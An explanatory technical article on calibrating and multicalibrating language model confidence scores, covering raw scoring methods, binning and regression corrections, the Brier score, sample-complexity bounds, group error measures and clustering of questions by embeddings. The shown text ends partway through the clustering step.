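# Multicalibrated confidence scores for language model answers: methods, measured gains and limits

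## Confidence scores, calibration and why groups matter

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct. Software can use the score to colour doubtful passages, add a warning, send the question to a human or hold the answer back. These uses depend on calibration, which means that the score matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Multicalibration is stricter because it also requires this match within many overlapping groups of questions and answers, such as medical questions and questions that call for arithmetic.

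Leading models still often guess when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

All the methods start from labelled question-and-answer pairs. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives typical examples. A model is asked about the time zone of Toronto and answers "CET" with a confidence of 0.8, and the label is "incorrect". It is then asked whether Singapore has a prime minister and answers "yes", again with a confidence of 0.8, and the label is "correct". Here $x$ is the pair of question and answer, $y$ is its label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect)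 and $f(x)$ is the confidence score. A calibration set is a collection of labelled pairs from which a method learns its corrections.

Whoever labels the answers decides what counts as correct. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, the paper that brought multicalibration to this problem, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) deliberately leave the definition of correctness open and call any answer labelled 0 a hallucination. Five of their six datasets came with the correct options marked. The sixth, the trivia collection TriviaQA, has only a key of accepted answers, so they had a model generate four answers to each question and labelled each one by its word overlap with the key. A score fitted to labels like these estimates the chance that an answer passes the overlap test, which is close but not identical to the chance that it is right.

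### Where the raw scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most raw confidence scores come from these probabilities.

For the True/False score, the software shows the model the question together with the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and tells it to reply only with True or False. If $T$ is the probability of "True" as the next token and $F$ that of "False", the score is

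$$f(x)=\frac{T}{T+F}.$$

The division removes the probability assigned to other words. With 0.60 on True and 0.20 on False, the score is 0.75. The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, who used models of up to 52 billion parameters and called the score P(True). They found it well calibrated when the prompt contained some worked examples and less so without them. They also noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes judging those answers harder than judging someone else's.

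Inverse perplexity needs no second question. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer:

$$f(x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th, given the question and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.74. The trouble is that this number depends on wording as much as on fact. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to the same question, and the model has to divide its probability between them.

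Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty because each option is labeled with a letter, which is a single token. The software reads the probability of each letter, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and uses the largest as the score of the chosen answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated in this format, but both accuracy and calibration dropped when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

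The remaining common score is stated confidence, a percentage that the model is prompted to write with its answer. This works with any model, including the many commercial ones that do not expose token probabilities. The percentages shift with the phrasing of the prompt, and they are coarse. On one question set in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidences from models without a reasoning stage were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% for reasoning models.

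### Plain calibration and two ways to get it

Ideally $f(x)$ would equal the probability that this particular answer to this particular question is correct. Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons why that is too much to ask. A fixed answer is simply right or wrong, so its "probability" may be only 0 or 1, and nobody could learn such a function without seeing every possible pair. Plain calibration asks for less. It pools all the answers that share a score and requires

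$$\Pr(y=1\mid f(x)=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that occurs. The usual measure of failure in this literature takes the gap between $p$ and the share correct at each score level, squares it, and averages over the answers. (Many other papers report the expected calibration error, which averages absolute gaps and is sensitive to the number of bins.)

Histogram binning (HB) is the most direct way to achieve plain calibration. It rounds each score to the nearest point on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and replaces it with the share of calibration-set answers at that point that are correct. If 70% of the calibration answers with scores that round to 0.9 are correct, every future answer with such a score gets 0.7. The calibration error is zero on the calibration set by construction, but on new answers it depends on how many labelled answers each bin contained.

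Linear scaling (LS) fits only two numbers, a shift $a$ and a slope $b$, to the log-odds of the score:

$$\text{new log-odds}=a+b\cdot\log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)},$$

and then converts the result back to a probability. The fit chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the squared error as small as possible. With $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This is the typical repair for scores that are too extreme. Two numbers need little data, but they cannot fix an error that rises and falls irregularly along the scale, as HB can.

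### The Brier score

The standard summary of how good a set of scores is, calibration included, is the Brier score: the mean of $(f(x)-y)^2$ over all answers. Lower is better. It splits into two parts. Consider the answers with score $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them that are correct. Writing $p-y$ as $(p-q)+(q-y)$ and squaring gives a cross term that averages to zero, because $y$ averages to $q$ among these answers. What remains is

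$$\text{mean of }(p-y)^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap, and the second is the variation in correctness left among answers with the same score. Averaging over score levels gives the same split for the whole Brier score. For answers with score 0.9 of which 70% are correct, the sum is $0.04+0.21=0.25$. HB moves the score to 0.7, which removes the 0.04. A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, because the improvement may have come entirely from the second term.

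Because $q(1-q)$ is never more than 0.25, no calibrated score can have a Brier score above 0.25. Raw scores often do. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, scored answers of the model Qwen3-8B on two sets of exam questions (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and measured the Brier score on answers that they had kept out of the fitting:

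| Benchmark | Raw score | After HB |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 |

On three of the four, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have done better than using the raw score. Plain calibration therefore already helps a great deal, and it is the baseline that any method with groups has to beat.

A useless score can also be calibrated. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and the software attaches 0.7 to every one of them. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and any threshold will show either all the answers or none. Its Brier score is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, all of it from the second term. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, a population in which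 half the members have probability 1 and half have probability 0. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is calibrated there, even though it is as bad as a calibrated prediction can be.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for a percentage with each answer to 200 unpublished four-option questions. The best Brier score was 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the worst was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, which is what a random guesser earns by stating 25% every time ($0.25\times0.75$). A model can do worse than this guesser without any calibration error. For example, a model that is right half the time and states 50% on every question scores 0.25. That is the highest score possible without calibration error, so at least 0.117 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 must be calibration error.

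### When the average hides two errors

Suppose 1,000 answers all have a score of 0.8. Half answer mathematics questions, and 300 of these 500 (60%) are correct. The other half answer geography questions, and all 500 are correct. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 are correct, so plain calibration holds exactly, but the score is 0.2 too high for mathematics and 0.2 too low for geography. A person who asks only about mathematics will find that two in five answers are wrong, rather than the one in five expected from the score.

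Neither HB nor LS can fix this. The score is their only input, so all 1,000 answers would get the same new score, and 0.8 is already the best single number. A method that also used the subject would assign 0.6 to mathematics and 1.0 to geography. The scores would still be calibrated, and the Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. The original Brier score included this 0.04 in its term for variation among answers with the same score.

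Real confidence scores err in opposite directions on different kinds of question. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling particular words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not know. These are averages over categories of 50 questions each, chosen to provoke different failures, so the differences may be smaller in ordinary use. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also found that the amount of overconfidence varied between question sets.

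### Groups, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A group is a set of question-and-answer pairs defined by a yes-or-no rule $g$, where $g(x)=1$ if the pair $x$ is in the group and $g(x)=0$ otherwise. Groups may overlap, because one question can be about mathematics and also require high-school knowledge. The rule can use anything about the question, the answer or the user, as long as the software can evaluate it when a new answer arrives.

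Multiaccuracy, also called group-conditional unbiasedness, requires the average score in each group to equal the share of correct answers there:

$$\mathbb{E}[y-f(x)\mid g(x)=1]=0\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

The mathematics-and-geography scores fail this test, since the average score in mathematics is 0.8 and the share correct is 0.6. Multicalibration requires the match at each score level within each group:

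$$\mathbb{E}[y-f(x)\mid f(x)=p,\;g(x)=1]=0\quad\text{for every } g \text{ and every } p.$$

Plain calibration is the special case with a single group that contains everything. Exact multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, because scores that are right at every level of a group are right on average over it. The reverse does not hold, as these invented figures for 400 answers show:

| Group | Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
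|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Law | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| History | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| History | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

In law the average score is 0.6 and 120 of the 200 answers are correct, so the average score matches the accuracy. The same is true of history, so multiaccuracy holds. Plain calibration holds too, because across both subjects 160 of the 200 answers scored 0.8 are correct, as are 80 of the 200 scored 0.4. But the law scores are overconfident at 0.8 and underconfident at 0.4. A law answer scored 0.8 is no more likely to be correct than one scored 0.4, so a lawyer gains nothing by trusting only the high scores. The history scores have the opposite error, too low at 0.8 and too high at 0.4. These errors show up only when each group is checked at each score level.

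The measure for that check is the group calibration error, which the papers abbreviate as gASCE (group average squared calibration error). Fedorova and colleagues write it as

$$\text{gASCE}(f,g)=\sum_{v}\Pr[f(x)=v\mid g(x)=1]\,\big(v-\mathbb{E}[y\mid f(x)=v,\,g(x)=1]\big)^2.$$

The law group's gASCE is $0.5\times0.2^2+0.5\times0.2^2=0.04$. With finite data, no method gets this to exactly zero, so the working definition sets a tolerance $\alpha$. A score is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated if the gASCE of every group is at most $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of all answers. This makes the guarantee much weaker for small groups. With $\alpha=0.001$, a group with half of the answers may have a gASCE of 0.002, which is a typical gap of about 0.04 between the score and the share of correct answers. A group with 1% of the answers may have a gASCE of 0.1, a typical gap of about 0.32,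 so the definition guarantees little for medical questions if they are that rare.

The guarantee also covers only the listed groups. In an example by Fedorova and colleagues, one group holds two equally likely pairs, both with score 0.2, but one answer is certainly right and the other certainly wrong. The share correct is 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.09. This is within the 0.3 that their tolerance allows for a group of that size, so the correction procedure leaves both scores alone, even though the right answer's score is 0.8 too low. Adding a group that contains only the right answer would let the procedure detect the error. With one group for every possible pair, multicalibration would force each score to equal the true probability for that pair, an ideal that nobody can learn from a finite sample. In practice, the choice of groups falls between a single group and one group per pair, and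 it determines how much the method can improve on HB.

Multicalibration comes from research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in a paper at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. They were concerned with cases like a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the prediction is calibrated over the community, but the lender still turns away members who would have repaid. They therefore required calibration on every sufficiently large set of people that a simple computation could identify from the recorded data, not only on sets defined by race or gender. This is feasible for a lender because its records already include attributes such as age, postcode and income.

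A prompt is text and has no columns of attributes, which Detommaso and colleagues name as a key difficulty in applying multicalibration to language models. Someone must first produce the attributes, either by clustering similar texts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

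## What the algorithms guarantee and how many labelled answers they need

Once the groups are defined by yes-or-no rules, two algorithms can use them. Iterative grouped histogram binning (IGHB) aims for multicalibration, and group-conditional unbiased logistic regression (GCULR) aims for the weaker multiaccuracy. Detommaso and colleagues state guarantees for both that assume the user knows the exact share of correct answers in every group. In practice, the user must estimate these shares from a calibration set, which causes most of the difficulty.

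### IGHB step by step

Call the answers in one group at one score level a cell. IGHB finds the cell with the worst error, repairs it as HB would, and starts again. For a chosen tolerance $\alpha$, it works as follows:

1. Round every score to a grid with a spacing of at most $\alpha$.
2. Multiply each group's calibration error (gASCE) by the group's share of all answers. Stop if no product is above $\alpha$.
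3. Otherwise, compute for every cell its share of all answers times the squared gap between its score and its share correct. Pick the cell with the largest value.
4. Replace the score in that cell by the share correct there, round it to the grid, and go back to step 2.

Of the 1,000 answers with score 0.8, half are in mathematics, where 60% are correct, and half are in geography, where 100% are correct. Each group's accuracy differs from its score by 0.2, so each cell has a weighted squared error of $0.5\times0.2^2=0.02$, which is above the tolerance $\alpha=0.01$. The first correction moves mathematics from 0.8 to 0.6, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.14. The second moves geography from 0.8 to 1.0, and the Brier score falls to 0.12. Each group's score now equals its accuracy, so the procedure stops. With $\alpha=0.05$, it would have made no corrections.

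These two groups do not overlap, so a separate run of HB on each would have done the same job. Overlap is what makes the repetition necessary. Suppose 300 answers all have score 0.6. Of these, 100 are about university mathematics (30 correct), 100 about school mathematics (50 correct) and 100 about other school subjects (90 correct). The two groups are "mathematics" and "school level", and school mathematics belongs to both. With a small enough tolerance, and ignoring rounding, IGHB makes four corrections:

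| Round | Cell | Answers in it | New score | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics at 0.6 | all mathematics | 0.4 | 0.0267 |
| 2 | School level at 0.6 | other school subjects | 0.9 | 0.0300 |
| 3 | School level at 0.4 | school mathematics | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | Mathematics at 0.4 | university mathematics | 0.3 | 0.0033 |

After round 1 the mathematics group is calibrated, since all its answers have score 0.4 and 40% of them are correct. Round 3 then changes the score of the school mathematics answers. This leaves only university mathematics at 0.4, where 30% of answers are correct, so round 4 has to correct the group again. In the end all three kinds of question have the right score, although both groups contain more than one kind. To score a new answer, the software applies the same corrections in the same order, using only the raw score and the group memberships.

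### Why it must stop

Let a cell hold a share $w$ of all answers, with score $p$ and share correct $q$. By the split of the Brier score into two terms, the mean squared error inside the cell is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$ before the correction and $q(1-q)$ after it. No other answer changes. The Brier score therefore falls by exactly

$$w\,(p-q)^2,$$

the cell's share of the answers times its squared bias. This is also the quantity that IGHB uses to choose the cell, so each round takes the largest improvement available from a single cell.

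IGHB must halt because every round lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score cannot fall below zero. A round takes place only when some group's product in step 2 is above $\alpha$. That product is the sum of the weighted squared errors of the group's cells. There are about $1/\alpha$ cells, so the largest weighted squared error must be at least about $\alpha^2$. Correcting that cell lowers the Brier score by this amount, though rounding the new score to the grid can undo up to $\alpha^2/4$ of the gain. Using a conservative net gain of $\alpha^2/4$ per round, Detommaso and colleagues conclude that IGHB halts in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. For $\alpha=0.01$, this worst-case bound is 40,000 rounds, far more than the two in the first example. Only the initial rounding can make the Brier score worse overall, by at most about $\alpha$.

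Multicalibration therefore does not require giving up accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, whose original algorithm uses the same loop, stressed that this distinguishes multicalibration from fairness criteria that require equal error rates across groups, which can force a predictor away from the true probabilities.

### GCULR: multiaccuracy from one regression

GCULR gets its guarantee without a loop. It adds one number $\lambda_g$ for each group to the log-odds of the score:

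$$\log\frac{\hat f(x)}{1-\hat f(x)}=\log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}+\sum_{g}\lambda_g\,g(x).$$

An answer in three groups gets the sum of three adjustments. The fit chooses the $\lambda_g$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the usual loss of logistic regression:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[y\log\hat f(x)+(1-y)\log(1-\hat f(x))\big].$$

Write $z$ for the new log-odds. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $\hat f(x)-y$ for each answer, and the derivative of $z$ with respect to $\lambda_g$ is $g(x)$. By the chain rule,

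$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda_g}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(\hat f(x)-y)\big]=\Pr[g(x)=1]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x)-y\mid g(x)=1\big].$$

At the optimum this derivative is zero for every group, so the average score in each group equals the share of correct answers there, which is multiaccuracy. (Detommaso and colleagues differentiate as though the $\lambda_g$ entered the score directly rather than its log-odds, but their conclusion is still right.) The argument also holds if the shift and slope of LS are included in the same fit, but with a penalty on large coefficients the equality would no longer be exact.

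In the first example, the mathematics score has to fall from 0.8 to 0.6, so its coefficient is $\log1.5-\log4=-0.98$. The geography coefficient has no finite optimum because all the geography answers are correct, so the loss keeps falling as the coefficient grows. Software has to stop the fitting at a score close to 1.

GCULR cannot repair errors that cancel within a group. The earlier law-and-history scores already satisfy multiaccuracy, so all the derivatives are zero when every $\lambda_g$ is zero, and GCULR leaves the scores unchanged. IGHB would give every law answer 0.6 and move the history scores to 1.0 and 0.2, which would lower the Brier score by 0.04.

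### How many labels a cell needs

The share correct in a cell with $n$ labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is largest at $q=0.5$. Suppose there are 5,000 labelled answers and ten score bins, and that each group's answers spread evenly over the bins. The precision then depends on the size of the group:

| Group's share of answers | Labels per cell | Standard error | Total labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
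|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.03 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.07 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.22 | 100,000 |

The last column is $0.25/0.05^2=100$ labels per cell, multiplied by ten bins and divided by the group's share. Real scores bunch together, so some cells get more than 100 labels and others fewer.

A correction based on 5 labels can easily make a score worse. It replaces the squared error of the current score $p$, which is $(p-q)^2$, with that of the new estimate, which averages $q(1-q)/n$. On new answers, the correction helps on average only if the gap between $p$ and $q$ is larger than the standard error of the estimate. With 5 labels, a score in the 1% group would have to be wrong by more than 0.22 for a correction to help. On the calibration set, every correction appears to help, because the same labels set the new score and measure the result.

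IGHB makes this worse by choosing the cell with the largest observed error, which is often a cell where chance has exaggerated the error. Detommaso and colleagues identify such small cells as a source of overfitting, and their modified version, IGLB, corrects larger sets of answers and stops early. GCULR estimates one number per group instead of ten, so it can use all 50 labels for the 1% group, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 10,000 labels in total, a tenth of the number needed for the cells.

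The tolerance $\alpha$ is little help in choosing the number of bins. Limiting the typical gap to 0.05 in a group that makes up 1% of answers requires $\alpha = 0.01\times0.05^2=0.000025$, for which the theorem uses a grid of 40,000 levels. With 5,000 labelled answers, most of those levels would be empty, so a user has to pick a coarser grid that the theorem does not cover.

Reusing labels across rounds makes the error harder to bound. Standard bounds limit the error in all cells at once when the cells are fixed in advance. But each correction changes which answers share a score, so the labels influence which cells IGHB examines next. Using fresh labels in every round would solve this, but it would require far more labelled answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead used differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single label can affect the outcome much. This let them reuse one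 sample and still prove that the result carries over to new cases.

### Formal bounds on the number of labels

The calculation above takes one group and a fixed set of bins. The formal results ask how many labels are enough for any distribution of questions and answers and any list of $k$ groups. Most of the recent ones measure the error by

$$\max_{g}\sum_v \Pr[f(x)=v,\,g(x)=1]\;\big|v-\mathbb{E}[y\mid f(x)=v,\,g(x)=1]\big|.$$

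This is the average absolute gap inside a group multiplied by the group's share of all answers, for the group where that product is largest. Unlike gASCE, it uses absolute instead of squared gaps and weights them by the group's share. Let $\varepsilon$ be the maximum allowed value of this measure.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) proves that order $\log k/\varepsilon^3$ labels are enough, up to further logarithmic factors, and that no method can in general use fewer than order $1/\varepsilon^3$ once there are more than a few groups. Plain calibration needs only order $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because a method can give every answer the same score, the overall share correct, and so has only one average to estimate.

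The cube comes from a trade-off between rounding error and noise. With $K$ score levels, rounding adds an error of about $1/K$, while the noise summed over the levels is about $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $n$ labels. The two balance when $K$ is about $n^{1/3}$, which gives an error of about $n^{-1/3}$. To show that no algorithm can do better, Collina and colleagues built a hard case with $m\approx1/\varepsilon$ distinct inputs. The true probabilities of these inputs rise in steps, with hidden variations of order $1/m$ in the step heights. With a small family of groups, an algorithm must learn nearly all of these heights to have a low error. Detecting a difference of $1/m$ takes about $m^2$ labels per input, or about $m^3$ for all $m$ inputs.

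With very few groups, recording the share of correct answers in each combination of group memberships avoids the $1/\varepsilon^3$ dependence. There are at most $2^k$ combinations for $k$ groups, so this takes about $2^k/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The factor $2^k$ is 8 for three groups but over a million for twenty. This method also discards the raw score.

The algorithm behind the bound of Collina and colleagues draws each score at random, so the same answer could get a high score one time and a low score the next. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a method that produces fixed scores from about $1/\varepsilon^3+\log k/\varepsilon^2$ labels, under the same error measure. The number of groups, $k$, affects only the smaller term, so in theory adding groups takes few extra labels compared with tightening the tolerance, $\varepsilon$.

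Both methods go through the groups one by one, which works for a few dozen topics but is impossible for a family such as all small decision trees over a set of attributes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm for such families that calls a routine to find the best-fitting group instead of listing them all. It needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ labels, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity that is at most $\log_2k$ for a finite list of $k$ groups. The error measure is the same up to a constant factor, except that each group's rule takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0.

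A weaker guarantee needs fewer labelled answers. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies scores that satisfy both plain calibration and multiaccuracy, as the law-and-history scores do. The following table omits constants and most logarithmic factors, so its last column can be used to compare the rows but not to decide how many answers to label.

| Guarantee | What must be at most $\varepsilon$ | Order of labels | $\varepsilon=0.05$, 20 groups |
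|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | Average absolute gap over score levels | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Multiaccuracy | Group's share times the gap between its average score and share correct | $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,200 |
| Both of these | The larger of the two errors above | $\log k/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | 3,000 |
| Multicalibration | Group's share times its average absolute gap over score levels | $\log k/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon^3$ | 9,200 |

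The guarantee in the third row allows random scores. Lu and colleagues proved that fixed scores need more labelled answers to meet it, about 5,400 in the same units. For full multicalibration, Noarov and Roth found that fixed scores do not need more labelled answers than random ones.

As with the tolerance $\alpha$, weighting by group share weakens the guarantee for rare topics. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a group with 1% of the answers cannot violate the bound, because its weighted error is at most 0.01. To guarantee an average gap of 0.05 inside that group, $\varepsilon$ must be 0.0005, which makes $1/\varepsilon^3$ 8 billion. The first bound, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, is of similar size. It takes about $\log k/(\tau^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$ labels to achieve a gap of at most $\tau$ at each score level in every group with a share of at least $\gamma$, except at levels that together hold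 a small fraction of the group. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, that is 14 billion times $\log k$.

The formal bounds require billions of labels, far more than the 100,000 from the simple calculation, because they must cover the worst case. A single $\varepsilon$ applies to all groups, so 0.0005 also has to hold for the whole set of answers, which takes a much finer grid than ten bins. The simple calculation, however, underestimates the number needed. It allows a standard error of 0.05 in each cell. Twenty groups and ten bins give 200 cells, and about ten of them would be off by more than two standard errors by chance alone. For a group this small, 100,000 labels is better treated as a minimum for ten bins than as a safe amount.

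### Measuring the error of a small group

Small groups are also hard to evaluate. The obvious estimate of gASCE uses held-out answers and puts the observed share correct in each bin in place of the true one. Squaring turns noise in either direction into apparent error. For a bin with $n$ labels and a true gap $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed squared gap}]=\delta^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated in a group of 50 answers spread evenly over ten bins. The true gASCE is zero, but the estimate averages about 0.03, equivalent to a typical gap of 0.18. This estimate is nearly as large as the badly miscalibrated law group's gASCE of 0.04. With 5,000 answers, the bias falls to about 0.0003. Ranking groups by estimated gASCE will therefore tend to put the smallest groups at the top, whatever their true calibration. Subtracting an estimate of the noise term corrects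 the average, but individual estimates still vary. Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but opposite errors within a wide bin can then cancel.

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure without bins. The method sorts a group's answers by score and keeps a running total of $(y-f(x))/n$, where $n$ is now the number of answers in the group. The total fluctuates around zero if the scores are calibrated, and drifts down over a stretch of overconfident scores. The group's error $D_g$, known as the Kuiper statistic, is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, which equals the largest total error over any interval of scores.

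They then divide by the standard deviation that the final total would have if the scores were perfectly calibrated:

$$\sigma_g=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,(1-f(x_i))}.$$

The overall measure is the largest value of $D_g/\sigma_g$ over all groups, multiplied by the $\sigma$ of the full set of answers, which puts it back on the scale of a calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated group of any size, $D_g$ averages at most about $1.6\,\sigma_g$, so small groups no longer appear miscalibrated just because they are small.

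If a set of mathematics answers all have score 0.8 but only 60% are correct, $D_g$ is about 0.2. With 500 answers, $\sigma_g$ is 0.018 and the ratio is about 11, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. With 50 answers the ratio is about 3.5. With 5 it is about 1.1, which could easily be due to chance. Guy and colleagues found that their measure became noisy when they did not divide by $\sigma_g$. They tested it on census and marketing data rather than on language models, but the statistical argument applies to scores from any source.

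The ratio measures how strong the evidence of an error is, not how much the error matters to someone who asks about that topic. A gap of 0.2 in a rare medical specialty gets a lower ratio than the same gap in a common subject, though it misleads each reader equally. It makes sense to report $D_g$ and the number of labels alongside the ratio.

Measuring a score's error requires labelled answers whichever statistic is used. Okoroafor shows that about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough to estimate the share-weighted error of a given score with $m$ levels. When $m$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, this is of the same order as the number needed to learn a multicalibrated score by going through the groups. An outside auditor may therefore need about as much data as the developer did.

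### What the guarantee assumes

All these results assume that new question-and-answer pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Detommaso and colleagues state the condition for prompts and add that the guarantee does not hold for prompts written by an adversary.

Multicalibrated scores can stay correct when the mix of known groups changes. Suppose mathematics grows from 50% to 90% of the questions in the first example, while accuracy within each subject stays the same. Scores of 0.6 for mathematics and 1.0 for geography are still correct, but plain calibration's single score of 0.8 is now too high, because overall accuracy has dropped to 64%. Guy and colleagues count this robustness among the main benefits of multicalibration. It does not extend to changes within a group. If the mathematics questions shift from arithmetic to proofs and no group separates the two, the 0.6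 can become wrong even if the share of mathematics stays the same. A new version of the language model can also make the scores wrong, since it writes different answers to the same questions.

An adversary can exploit even a perfectly calibrated score. Among answers scored 0.9, one in ten is wrong, so someone who tries many prompts can keep just the ones that produced wrong answers at that score. The guarantee holds on average over prompts that arrive in the ordinary way, not over prompts selected because their answers were wrong.

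## Sorting answers into groups by embeddings and by self-annotation

A group is useful in multicalibration only if the software can compute whether an answer belongs to it when the answer arrives, and if membership is related to errors in the confidence score. "Answers that users later report as wrong" would be ideal for finding errors, but nobody has the reports when the answer arrives. "Questions with an even number of letters" is easy to compute but unrelated to errors, so any correction based on it would be noise.

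The software also has to compute group membership the same way it did for the calibration set. If an update to the sorting tool moves some chemistry questions into physics, those questions get corrections that IGHB learned from physics questions.

Detommaso and colleagues look for groups that correlate with the probability of a correct answer. That correlation is not quite enough to show that a group's scores need correcting. Suppose 40% of algebra answers are correct, against 80% of the rest, and the scores are 0.4 for algebra and 0.8 for the rest. Algebra is strongly related to correctness, but the scores already match the accuracy in both groups.

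Fedorova and colleagues prove a version of this for groups added to an existing list. Under IGHB and similar procedures, an extra group can lower the final Brier score only if it offers a larger correction than the existing groups at some step, or if it is still miscalibrated once they are done. This condition does not guarantee an improvement. In one of their examples, with three equally common kinds of answer and a tolerance of 0.2, an extra group leads to worse scores:

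| Kind of answer | Share correct | Raw score | IGHB with one group (A and B) | IGHB after adding a group of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With one group, IGHB corrects A and B but not C, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13. With the extra group, A and C, which share the score 0.2 and are together 80% correct, have the largest weighted error. IGHB moves both to 0.8, which is already B's score, and stops with a Brier score of 0.32 because the remaining errors are within the tolerance. Continuing with a smaller tolerance would not lower the Brier score to 0.13 again, because A and B now have the same score and group memberships, so no later correction can separate them.

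Some groups should be included even if they don't lower the Brier score. Fedorova and colleagues call these groups externally important. For example, a hospital needs reliable confidence scores on medical questions.

### Clusters of similar questions

The clustering recipe of Detommaso and colleagues has four steps, beginning with a text embedding. This is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used the embedding model UAE-Large-V1, which turns each text into 1,024 numbers. Li and Li (2023), in *AnglE-optimized Text Embeddings*, describe the training method behind it. It uses pairs of texts with labels for similar or dissimilar, and measures the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

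$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Training adjusts the model until similar pairs have higher cosines than dissimilar ones. The cosine curve is nearly flat close to 1 and −1, which slows learning, so Li and Li add a term based on the difference in angle.

The next step uses UMAP to reduce the 1,024 numbers to 20. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours, then positions the texts in 20 dimensions to keep linked texts close together. This reduction makes the clustering feasible, because describing how the coordinates of one cluster vary together takes 210 parameters in 20 dimensions but about 525,000 in 1,024.

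The clustering itself uses a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as points drawn from $K$ bell-shaped clouds. Cloud $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ (its share of the points), a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that sets its width and shape. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which cloud each point came from and re-estimating the clouds. For a point $z$, the probability of having come from cloud $k$ is

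$$r_k(z)=\frac{\pi_k\,N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)},$$

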